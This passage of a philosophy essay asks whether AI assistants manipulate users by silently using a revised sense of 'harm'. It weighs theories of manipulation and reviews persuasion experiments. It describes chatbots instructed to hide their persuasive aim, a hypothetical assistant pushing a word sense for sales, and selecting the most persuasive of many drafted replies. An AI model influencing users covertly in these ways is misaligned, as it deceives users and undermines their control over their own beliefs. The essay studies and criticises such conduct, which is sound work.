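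Klenk also finds it odd that an act would stop being manipulation if the victim saw through it. C's developer does the same thing to the users who notice as to those who don't. He worries that governments that accepted the hidden-influence view would tell the public to be more alert, because that is easier than regulating companies. His objection about seeing through the manipulation is weaker than he suggests. Susser and colleagues call attempted covertness central to manipulation, and say only that manipulators haven't succeeded if their target is aware of what they are doing. They can therefore still criticise C's developer for trying.

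On Klenk's definition, you aim to manipulate people if you aim to get them to do, think or feel something by some method and don't care whether the method shows them any reasons they may have for it. A typical manipulator would have used the method even if it had shown people no reasons. Klenk originally called this carelessness. His later post *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word made readers imagine someone lazy, when many manipulators plan very carefully, so he now calls it indifference. He doesn't intend "manipulation" as a criticism. Parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining are manipulating the child, and Klenk suspects that this is often fine.

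C is also manipulative on this definition. So is a variant of C whose developer has never considered what "harm" ought to cover and only wants to sell software. Noggle's theory has trouble classifying this variant as manipulative, because a developer with no opinion about the right way to judge a remark isn't trying to make people judge it wrongly.

Whether B manipulates users depends on its developer's aim. Suppose the developer only wants the assistant to answer correctly, and the assistant says that the review would harm the friend because she would cry. The answer gives the user a reason for the verdict, but no reason to count crying as harm. If the developer also hopes that users will pick up the wide sense of "harm", and relies on repetition without caring whether they see any reason for it, then B manipulates them.

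Even A can fail Klenk's test. A developer might test fifty explanations of why distress is harm and keep the one that convinced the most users, whether or not it was a good argument. Users could still examine the explanation and reject it, but the developer would be using arguments as a means to produce agreement. The table's verdict on A assumes that the developer chose its arguments because it thinks they are good.

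| Theory | Intention required | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | None | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, read loosely | None | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading people astray (Noggle) | To move people away from what the influencer thinks ideal | No | No, unless the developer relies on a false belief | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | To influence people covertly | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
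| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | To influence people, though not to mislead them | No | Yes, if the developer means to spread the sense | Yes | Unclear |

### When nobody chose the sense

D counts as manipulation only on the loose version of bypassing, which would also make most parents manipulators. The other theories require someone with an aim, and it is hard to find such a person in D.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same problem with an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whatever makes people buy more or stay longer. It may end up with tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Some say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like".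 Others look for indifference to how the influence works, either in the system or in designers who took too little care.

D may have come about in a similar way. Suppose people scored its answers during training and tended to prefer the ones that took feelings seriously. Training would then have strengthened the wide sense of "harm". That wouldn't be simply an accident, even though nobody chose that sense and the people scoring the answers never thought about the word. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post in the same series as *Rethinking Manipulation*, recommends concentrating on influence that isn't accidental, which would include D's influence in this case. Another post, *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation by people with no bad intentions more likely. For example, a teacher might ask D to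 draft a letter to parents about playground teasing, and so spread the wide sense of "harm" under the teacher's own name.

Could D itself be indifferent in Klenk's sense? Writing before ChatGPT, Klenk doubted that machines could even aim to reveal reasons, because most of them couldn't understand causes. Assistants now explain causes and reasons well, so this is no longer a good ground for doubt. D can produce a decent argument for the wide sense if a user asks. But its one-word answers show that it would have used that sense without any argument, so it seems to meet the part of Klenk's definition about disregarding reasons. The other part requires an aim, and it is doubtful that D aims to get anyone to count distress as harm, even if it has other aims.

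Weaker requirements on intention help a little. Marcia Baron thinks that manipulators may aim to get their way while being reckless about how they do it, and may be unaware of that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, without consciously intending to. But Joan plausibly has a wish she hasn't admitted to herself, whereas the company behind D may have no wish at all about the word "harm".

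According to the encyclopedia entry, Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that manipulation has a strict definition. He judges whether something is manipulative by how closely it resembles clear cases. These typically involve features such as an intention to work someone like a mechanism, a lack of openness, and unwanted effects on the target. D lacks the intention but may have several of the other features, so on this view it is somewhat manipulative, though less so than C. That seems a fair description, but the company can't work out from it what to do.

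D is also unlikely to stay as it is, because someone at the company will probably eventually notice how the assistant uses "harm". The staff didn't create this habit, but if they then choose to keep it because users like the answers, and don't care whether users see any reason for the wide sense, they are indifferent in the way Klenk describes.

### Does the assistant implicitly recommend its sense?

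Neil Levy has argued that nudges, subtle and non-coercive ways of steering people's choices, often give people reasons. Kitsik illustrates his argument with a doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 99 percent chance of survival, rather than a 1 percent chance of death. On Levy's view, the doctor is implicitly recommending the operation, and the patient understands this. A doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have an operation, so the doctor hasn't bypassed the patient's reasoning.

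In the same way, an assistant that says a review would harm a friend implicitly recommends softening it, and most users would understand this. It is much less clear that the assistant also recommends a sense of the word. Patients can tell which way the doctor is leaning, but users who don't know that "harm" has two senses can't take the answer as advice to prefer one. Users who know the facts of the case may notice which sense the assistant is using, and they can treat it as a suggestion about how to use the word.

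How good a reason the suggestion gives them depends, as with deference, on who is behind it. It is sincere in B and insincere in C, and in D it expresses nobody's opinion.

The doctor's two ways of putting the odds also state the same fact, so patients who hear only one still know their real chance of survival. But a user who takes "harm" in the interest sense ends up with a false belief about the friend. Levy's argument may therefore excuse some framing effects but not an undeclared revision.

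### Control that people could reasonably resent

Kitsik can accept Levy's point that the doctor gave the patient a reason. A patient who later learns that the doctor picked the wording for its effect could still reasonably feel that the doctor took too much control of the decision. The doctor could have recommended the operation openly and explained why. For Kitsik, this kind of control is what makes the influence wrong, whether or not it bypassed anyone's reason.

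Her starting point is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people inquire or form beliefs, for the good of their own thinking and without consulting them. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who tend to give such evidence too much weight. But the usual definition also covers someone who rounds off the time when a stranger asks for it. Kitsik therefore picks out a narrower group of practices, which she calls paternalistic cognitive engineering. A practice belongs to it under three conditions:

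1. Someone deliberately shapes how other people form beliefs, relying on assumptions about how their minds work, in a way that they could reasonably regard as violating their sovereignty over their own beliefs.
2. The engineer doesn't consult these people, or asks them and then ignores what they say.
3. The aim is to improve their beliefs or what they pay attention to, perhaps as a means to some further good.

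The idea of sovereignty comes from Feinberg, who held that there is a domain in which each person alone decides what happens. Kitsik doesn't claim to know exactly where its borders lie. Some people resent a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level, while others are grateful, and she thinks both attitudes can be reasonable. But people's feeling invaded isn't enough to show that their sovereignty has been violated, since they sometimes feel that way when someone politely gives them good arguments against their politics.

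She thinks resentment is reasonable when engineers exercise significant control over people's beliefs but could, in principle, have persuaded, informed or educated them openly instead. The open method counts as available even if it is slower, more expensive and less effective. For example, a court could teach jurors about their biases, even if this worked less well than withholding the evidence.

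Reformers who want to widen "harm" may be assuming that people notice something sooner once they have a forceful word for it. They could also argue directly that distress deserves more attention. Kitsik points out that reformers with projects like this must have a case for the change to justify it at all, and asks why they don't put that case to the people whose attention they want to redirect.

Version A presents the case for the wide sense of "harm" to its users. Version B meets all three conditions if its developer adopted the wide sense to make users notice distress more. If the developer only wanted correct answers, it wasn't trying to shape anyone's thinking, and Kitsik's objection doesn't apply. Version C fails the third condition because its developer is after sales. Kitsik sets selfish engineering aside as a more obvious wrong, but if users could resent a developer for improving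 them without asking, they could surely also resent one for using them to increase sales. Version D fails the first condition, so it poses the same difficulty for Kitsik's account as for most theories of manipulation.

Kitsik concedes that reformers often can't reach a large population with their arguments, let alone convince everyone. This is a serious excuse for someone trying to change how a whole country talks, but not for an assistant, which is already in conversation with each user and can say in one sentence what it means by "harm".

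A better excuse for working on habits is that an undeclared revision might change more people than an open argument would. If Machery and Fischer are right about how hard concepts are to change, users who accept A's argument may go on thinking in the old way as long as everybody around them does. On Kitsik's view, though, open argument is still available even if another method works better.

### When the control might be justified

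Kitsik offers only a *pro tanto* reason against such projects. One possible defence of them is that chance, or people with bad motives, will shape our concepts anyway if well-meaning engineers hold back. Kitsik replies that, besides secret engineering and doing nothing, engineers can teach people how concepts affect thought and suggest improvements.

A second defence is that many people don't want to hear arguments about the word "harm" and would be glad to leave the matter to somebody sensible. Kitsik accepts that this attitude is reasonable but doubts that engineers are entitled to assume everybody shares it. She compares this to a spontaneous hug, which many people like but others reasonably regard as a violation of their bodily sovereignty. Perhaps one should ask first or hold back when one doesn't know how the other person feels about it, though she leaves the question open.

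The most promising defence appeals to other people's interests. Withholding evidence from jurors protects defendants and victims, and this may matter more than the jurors' control over their own thinking. But it isn't enough to say that better thinking usually benefits society, since that would also justify secretly playing quantum mechanics lectures to someone asleep. Kitsik concludes that we have to look at the details of each project, and compares two projects.

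In one example, activists try to stop people from using "rape" as a metaphor for a heavy defeat in football. They publish arguments, but they also unfriend people who use the metaphor and press editors to remove it. Kitsik thinks this is plausibly justified. The metaphor encourages clearly false beliefs, such as that victims should have fought harder, and those beliefs cause further suffering. It also hurts and insults victims, which is a reason to avoid it in any case.

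In the other case, activists want everyone to use "man" and "woman" in Haslanger's revised senses. They lobby institutions to require this, speak as if the words already had the new meanings, and dismiss objections as conservative backlash. Kitsik finds this harder to justify, even though gender equality is a worthy aim. The activists rely more on institutional power and social penalties. There is also more room for reasonable disagreement, because they draw attention to one important concern among several.

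A company that spread the wide sense of "harm" would be closer to the second group. Someone who thinks an evening's tears aren't harm needn't have any false beliefs about them, and may have good reasons, such as Mill's, for wanting a narrower concept. The company could claim to protect people from cruelty, but an assistant can warn users that a review will be very upsetting without using the word "harm". It is hard to see what other people would gain from the undeclared revision that they wouldn't get from this warning.

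### Persuaded but not consulted

Kitsik raises the same objection to Nimtz's proposal to convince a few people whom others follow. She argues that under this proposal, no one consults the people who follow without being convinced of the new usage, such as the surgeons in the hospital example.

Nimtz answers that Kitsik has misapplied her own standard. She contrasts paternalistic engineering with explicit persuasion, informing and educating, and his reformers use these methods with both nurses and surgeons. He thinks the charge of paternalism fits only the dark template, which relies on threats.

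Nimtz is right that his reformers persuade everyone of something, but a consultative reformer, in Kitsik's sense, also explains the project. Nimtz's procedure doesn't require anyone to tell the surgeons that the reformers chose the nurses because surgeons would follow the nurses. A surgeon who found this out later might feel manipulated, even though everything the reformers said was true. The reformers could avoid this complaint by mentioning their plan, and the surgeons might well go along with it anyway.

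This distinction between persuading and consulting matters for assistants too. Version A could use rational persuasion, giving users excellent arguments for the wide sense of "harm", while its developer did not tell them that it wanted to change how millions of people use the word. Some users might want to resist that project if they knew about it.

### Everybody uses moral words in some sense

The company could reply that all speakers use contested moral words without defining them. A neighbour who calls a parking rule unfair doesn't first say what fairness is. If that isn't manipulation, it seems arbitrary to hold an assistant to a stricter standard.

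Much of this is right. An assistant that defined "harm" every time it used the word would be very tiresome, and the definition would usually be pointless. If a parent asks whether bleach would harm a toddler, the answer is yes in both senses. The complaint concerns only answers that depend on the sense used, when the user may well have the other sense in mind and the difference matters. It applies equally to an assistant that uses the interest sense without saying so when talking to a user who counts distress as harm.

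The company might add that it has to use the word in some sense. Defenders of nudges make a similar point about cafeterias, which have to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that a man on a crowded train can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door to make the rival late for a job interview. The reply works well against C, whose developer takes advantage of the fact that the word has to mean something. It has less force against B if B's developer only wanted to answer correctly.

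Silence is also more misleading from an assistant than from the neighbour. People who know the neighbour learn that she calls everything unfair, and they take the word less seriously. They can also argue with her, which may change how she talks. Users know much less about how an assistant came to speak as it does, and may mistake its repeated answers for independent evidence of how people talk. They often come to it for information, so they are likely to hear "harm" as a claim about what will happen.

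A newspaper is a closer comparison. Editors choose terms for a large readership, often without explaining them in each article, and readers who notice sometimes complain of slanted language. Few people think every choice of house style is manipulative, but an editor who chose a word because readers would misunderstand it would be manipulating them. Assistants needn't be held to a stricter standard.

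We may also be able to state the complaint without settling what manipulation is. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature that made people suspect manipulation and ask whether it is objectionable. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

The first complaint the user with the novelist friend can make is that the answer left them with a false belief about the friend's career. This complaint applies in B, C and D, regardless of what anybody intended. If a company knows its users regularly misunderstand a word, it has the same kind of reason to correct the problem as it would if the assistant gave out wrong train times.

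The other complaint is that the assistant has gradually changed what users count as harm without anyone asking them. This complaint about how users were treated is strongest against C's developer and weaker against B's, and it applies to D's only once the company has found out and decided to leave things as they are. Its strength also depends on how much the answers change people's use of "harm", because Kitsik objects to significant control. If a year of such answers hardly affects that use, users could still resent the attempt, but they would have kept most of the control they stood to lose.

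## Experiments on changing people's concepts and moral judgements

No published experiment seems to have tested how people apply a moral word after using an AI assistant that gave it a revised sense. The closest evidence comes from studies of scientific concepts, verdicts on immoral acts, political opinions and word choice. An assistant might change one of these without changing the others, so it matters what each study measured.

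### Teaching people that Pluto isn't a planet

Many people still think of Pluto as a planet and believe that dinosaurs are extinct, although palaeontologists now count birds as dinosaurs. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tried to bring people's concepts into line with the experts'. They gave each participant an explanation of one of these changes, either about 200 words of text or a longer version with pictures. The explanations gave reasons and quoted sources such as NASA and the BBC.

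Landes and Reuter later sent the participants a second survey and made it look unrelated, because people who recognise a follow-up may simply repeat what the researchers taught them. It came from a different account, had a different design, and hid the relevant question among four others. The median gap between the two surveys was 5.1 hours, and the longest was about three days. Of the 730 people who received an explanation, 560 completed the second survey, and Landes and Reuter excluded 12 who guessed its purpose. They compared the other 548 with 361 people who hadn't seen any explanation.

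Each person took one of three tests. In the sorting test, they picked out the planets or dinosaurs from four items, which included Pluto or a seagull. In the second test, they completed the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...", and in the third, they listed three characteristics that came to mind. The two open-ended tests were meant to capture what people retrieve automatically, which is what a concept consists of on Machery's view. Landes and Reuter counted the answers that conflicted with the experts' view, such as "a planet" for Pluto or "extinct" for dinosaurs.

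| Test | Fewer conflicting answers about Pluto? | Fewer conflicting answers about dinosaurs? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Completing a sentence | Yes (p = 0.003) | No clear change (p = 0.089) |
| Listing characteristics | Yes (p = 0.005) | No clear change (p = 0.38) |

A small p means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the explanations had no effect. A few minutes of reading changed how people sorted both Pluto and seagulls. What people thought of unprompted clearly changed only for Pluto, where the share of conflicting answers was around 20 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. The version with pictures seemed to work better for Pluto than the plain text, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

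### Why "dinosaur" was harder

Landes and Reuter ran a follow-up study with 180 new participants to find out why the explanation about Pluto had worked better. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45 and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17. About half (49%) already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. So the explanation about Pluto may have worked better because many people had already partly accepted the change. It may also be easier to narrow a concept than to widen it, though the follow-up didn't settle this.

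Some of the difference may come from the tests themselves. "Pluto is ..." concerns the object that astronomers reclassified, while "Dinosaurs are ..." concerns the whole group. Someone who fully accepts that seagulls are dinosaurs could still picture a Tyrannosaurus and write "extinct". The closer equivalent would have been "Seagulls are ...", but hardly anyone would complete that with "dinosaurs", whatever they had learned.

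Landes and Reuter also consider the objection that they changed only people's beliefs. A person may sort a seagull with the dinosaurs because they remember a fact, or because they have learned a second, technical sense of "dinosaur", like the sense of "fruit" that includes tomatoes. Landes and Reuter accept that the sorting test may have measured something like this. They think the objection is weaker for the characteristics people listed, which seem less like statements of belief. They also note that real uptake takes years, whereas they measured it over hours and days.

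The wide sense of "harm" adds cases to the concept, as the revision of "dinosaur" does. People might therefore learn to say, when asked, that an evening's tears are harm, but continue to think of injuries and ruined careers when they hear the word. But Landes and Reuter could appeal to recognised experts, which nobody revising "harm" could do. They also chose scientific concepts, partly because they thought it would be unethical to use their authority to spread concepts that weren't in the participants' interests. An assistant that makes an undeclared revision doesn't explain it, so the experiment is better evidence about version A, which explains its sense of "harm", than about the other three.

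### Chatbots that argued about immoral acts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied moral verdicts. Their 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at the job and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating for four of the acts, and for the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

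The chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. To make people more lenient, it brought up factors such as the person's motives and the pressure they were under. To make them stricter, it raised foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role and the people affected. It was also instructed not to reveal which way it was arguing.

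| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed, and two weeks later they still differed significantly from the first ratings. Teng and colleagues say the effect got stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant. The chatbot had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

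These are judgements about particular cases, so they don't show that anyone's concept of immorality changed. A participant who became more lenient towards the manager may have thought of a motive they hadn't considered, and may still count the same things as immoral once the motive is clear. They would then have changed their mind in the ordinary way, and partly for reasons. But the chatbot hid its aim, so it persuaded the participants without consulting them, in Kitsik's sense.

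### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

An extreme rating is often extreme partly by chance. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 may be in a bad mood, and would probably give a slightly lower rating on another day even if nobody had talked to them about it. This effect, called regression to the mean, tends to bring high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions in which the chatbot was meant to move them.

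Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the acts the chatbot hadn't discussed into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Five minutes later, the ratings of these acts hadn't changed significantly, while the ratings of the discussed acts had. This is good evidence that regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had brought down stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the supplementary test doesn't compare how far each set of ratings had fallen since the start. If the ratings of undiscussed acts had fallen just as far by then, none of the chatbot's effect would remain. For low ratings,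 the corresponding test over the two weeks found no significant difference between discussed and undiscussed acts.

The paper's overall measure compares the first ratings with those two weeks later, but it doesn't correct for regression either. For discussed acts, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, whether up or down, while for undiscussed acts it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose a person rates one act 6 and another 4, and both ratings drift to 5 by chance. If the chatbot had argued for lowering the first rating and raising the second, the measure would record changes of 17% and 25%, an average of 21%. If it hadn't discussed the acts, the measure would record −17% and 25%, an average of 4%. The chatbot would therefore seem persuasive even though both ratings changed only by chance.

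A better design would have randomized the direction of persuasion for each act, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed a high rating higher. It would also have included a chatbot that discussed the acts without taking a side. Thinking about a manager's reasons for five minutes might moderate an extreme rating even if the chatbot wasn't trying to change it, and comparison with a conversation about pets can't rule that out.

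### Whether people noticed

Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the persuasive and the neutral chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Similar ratings don't show this, since jurors may like a defence lawyer and find the lawyer convincing while knowing which verdict the lawyer wants. The experiment was also small enough to miss a modest difference in the ratings. Many participants may well have missed the chatbot's aim, since it was instructed to hide it, but to find out, the researchers would have had to ask them.

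### A chatbot with nothing to argue for

Most assistants aren't trying to change a user's moral views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether conversation alone could change them. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The others read a fixed AI-written text about it. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about which values mattered most to them.

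People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to their relations with other people than those who had read the fixed text. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, depending on the chatbot. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk almost to zero.

This study measured the priority people give to different values and didn't test what any word means to them. It is still relevant to version D, the assistant whose sense of "harm" nobody chose, because it shows that a chatbot can influence people in ways nobody instructed it to. The quick fading is reassuring for someone who uses an assistant once, but the experiment didn't test whether brief shifts add up for someone who talks to one every day.

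### Writing assistants with opinions

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting words while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and shifted their opinions in a survey afterwards.

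Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, studied the same kind of influence on several other questions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these included standardized testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Scientific American reports that people's attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, even among people who used none of the suggested text. Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed.

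PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in users' attitudes. Rahman and colleagues also describe the warnings as ineffective. They add that the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text, so the effect can't just be due to people reading one side's points.

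*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how such an assistant may influence people who think for themselves. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw, so they never judged the others. The study wasn't strictly causal, but its account fits the other results and would help explain why warnings failed. People who know that an assistant is biased can reject its bad suggestions, but they may not think of the good points it left out.

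However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people acquired in experiments on medical decisions. This may be because a medical decision can turn out to be plainly wrong, which gives people who have been warned a way to check the AI's answer. Opinions about the death penalty, or about whether distress counts as harm, can't be checked in the same way.

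All of these writing studies measured opinions. An assistant could make someone more favorable to the death penalty without changing their concept of punishment or justice.

### What makes political chatbots persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and describes them as the largest investigation of AI persuasion to date. A model tried to persuade each person of a position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then tested whether these people agreed with the position more than people who hadn't had such a conversation. Like the writing studies, these experiments measured opinions.

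The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. They then moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average.

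Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains much of the difference in persuasiveness between the models and methods they tested. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But they varied the instructions and didn't directly control the number of claims, so something else about information-heavy conversations could be partly responsible.

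The extra claims were also less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims, because telling a model to make things up led to more falsehoods but not more persuasion. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

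GPT-4o could make more than 25 factual claims in a conversation, and hardly anyone can check that many in nine minutes. So although this kind of persuasion looks rational, the people it persuades are partly responding to reasons and partly trusting that the reasons are true.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made some models more persuasive by having them draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models. A developer could use the same method to pick the most convincing case for the wide sense of "harm", which is how version A could fail Klenk's test.

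These results give reason to worry about version A, because an assistant that argues openly for a revised concept might persuade many people, some of them with false claims. The results provide much less evidence about an assistant that just uses the word without giving people new information about what it should mean.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Studies of vocabulary more directly address what repeated use does on its own. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific writing, but that may only be because people were pasting in text from ChatGPT. Researchers therefore turned to unscripted speech.

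Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have since extended their data to podcasts published up to April 2026, and analysed 737,083 hours of conversation. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than estimated between 13 and 18 months after the release. It then fell below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than estimated.

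Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. When the researchers asked an open question about the chatbot's language, only 15 people (3%) had noticed its choice of words. An open question is a better test of awareness than the one Teng and colleagues used.

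Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller effect in 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts. They tracked 20 words that chatbots are known to favor. As a group, these words became moderately more common after 2022, while the frequency of their synonyms hardly changed. But six of the 20 became less common, and some of the increases may be due to changes in subject. "Align", for example, rose by 37%, and people on technology podcasts now have more reason to talk about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise. Yakura and colleagues have better evidence that it did, because the change they found began around ChatGPT's release and was greatest for the words ChatGPT favored most.

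Landes (2025), in *Conceptual engineering should be empirical*, distinguishes a word's label from the psychological states and the things in the world associated with it. The podcast studies and the picture game measured only which labels people used. Someone who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup" still sorts the crockery the same way. An assistant that changes what "harm" covers would keep the label but change how people sort cases. Switching between two synonyms when nothing depends on the choice is also probably easier than starting to blame people for making someone cry for an evening.

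"Delve" is also more noticeable than "harm". Its use later fell, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that people started to avoid it once it became a well-known sign of AI writing, although OpenAI's newer models also used it less. If people did avoid it for that reason, they can resist a chatbot's influence on their vocabulary when they notice it. But "harm" is an ordinary word, so an assistant could widen its meaning without sounding unusual.

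### What an experiment on "harm" would need

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports something closer to a shift in a category's boundary. Participants looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own, which they did about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Working with the algorithm also made their judgements more biased. But judging whether faces are sad or happy isn't a moral judgement, and the participants could see that the algorithm was answering the same question they were, whereas someone who asks about a friend's novel isn't asking what "harm" means.

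A direct test could combine this kind of repeated exposure with Landes and Reuter's disguised follow-up. Two groups would use an assistant for several weeks. The assistant would give both groups the same facts and advice, but it would tell one group that a remark would "harm" somebody and the other that the remark would "upset" them. Random assignment would separate the assistant's influence from other causes, such as concept creep.

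Weeks later, participants would take a survey from an apparently unrelated source. They would read about the hit-and-run driver and the passer-by who felt wretched for the rest of the day, then answer whom the driver had harmed. Because the description would include all the facts, a difference between the groups couldn't come from different beliefs about what had happened. Participants should also report what comes to mind when they hear the word "harm", since this may stay the same even if they sort cases differently. A separate question should cover how they think most other people use the word.

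The researchers would also need to ask whether the driver deserves blame or owes the passer-by an apology. If people in the first group were more likely to say that the driver had harmed the passer-by, but no more likely to blame the driver or expect an apology, "harm" would have lost some of its moral force for them. If they also blamed the driver more, the word would have kept its force in the new cases.

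## What disclosure changes and what it leaves in place

If users don't know that an assistant counts an evening of crying as harm, its developer can have it tell them. This takes little effort and seems an obvious remedy for an undeclared revision of the concept of harm. But a developer could disclose several things, and a user who learns one of them may still know nothing about the others.

| What the user learns | What this puts right | What it leaves in place |
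|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | The user won't take it for another member of the community | The user doesn't know what it means by "harm" |
| It aims to influence the user | The aim is no longer hidden | The user doesn't know which words to watch |
| It uses "harm" in a special sense | The user has a reason to ask about the word | The user can't tell what the answer predicts |
| What that sense is, and where it differs from other people's | The user no longer has a false belief about the friend's career | The user has no reason to adopt or reject the sense |
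| Who chose the sense, why, and what the rivals are | The user can judge the reasons and knows whom to blame | The user may have no say in the choice |

The definition is most useful to the user with the novelist friend. Someone who knows that the assistant's "harm" includes distress can read "it would harm her" as a prediction about how she would feel that evening. They also won't mistake the answer for evidence of how most people talk. Nobody has settled which sense of "harm" is the ordinary one, so the developer may not know, but the assistant can mention that people use the word in both ways.

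If the assistant announced "my developer would like you to judge your colleagues' messages more strictly", version C's aim would no longer be hidden, but users still wouldn't know that the developer was pursuing it through the word "harm". General warnings also did little to help people who used biased writing assistants.

The developer's reasons matter more to some users than to others. Version C's developer could define "harm" accurately but falsely claim to have chosen the wide sense out of concern for kindness. A user who weighs the argument from kindness loses little, because a bad motive doesn't make an argument worse. But a user who accepts the wide sense because the developer seems to have thought hard about it is relying on something false. To be accurate, version D's developer would have to say that the assistant picked up the sense in training and nobody chose it. Few companies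 would want to publish that, but users would learn from it that there is no considered judgement to defer to.

### One reply in three versions

Suppose a user asks whether a blunt review would harm a friend who has just published a novel. An undeclared reply might be:

> Yes. A review that blunt would harm her, so I'd soften it.

A labelled reply gives the sense of the word and the facts behind the verdict:

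It would probably upset her for an evening. I count that as harm, though many people wouldn't, and I don't expect it to affect her health or her career. I'd soften it.

An argued reply adds who chose the sense, a reason for it and the main rival:

> The review would probably upset her for an evening, and I don't expect it to affect her health or her career. The company that built me has me count that distress as harm, because it makes her life worse while it lasts and people tend to overlook it. Others keep "harm" for lasting damage, partly because people often treat harm as grounds for stopping someone. By their standard, the review wouldn't harm her. I'd soften it, but you may think honest criticism is worth upsetting her for an evening.

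A user who gets the undeclared reply can reject the advice or dispute what they take to be the prediction. They might answer that one review won't hurt her career, and the assistant might then explain that it only meant she would be upset. But the user gets this explanation only if they happen to raise the right objection.

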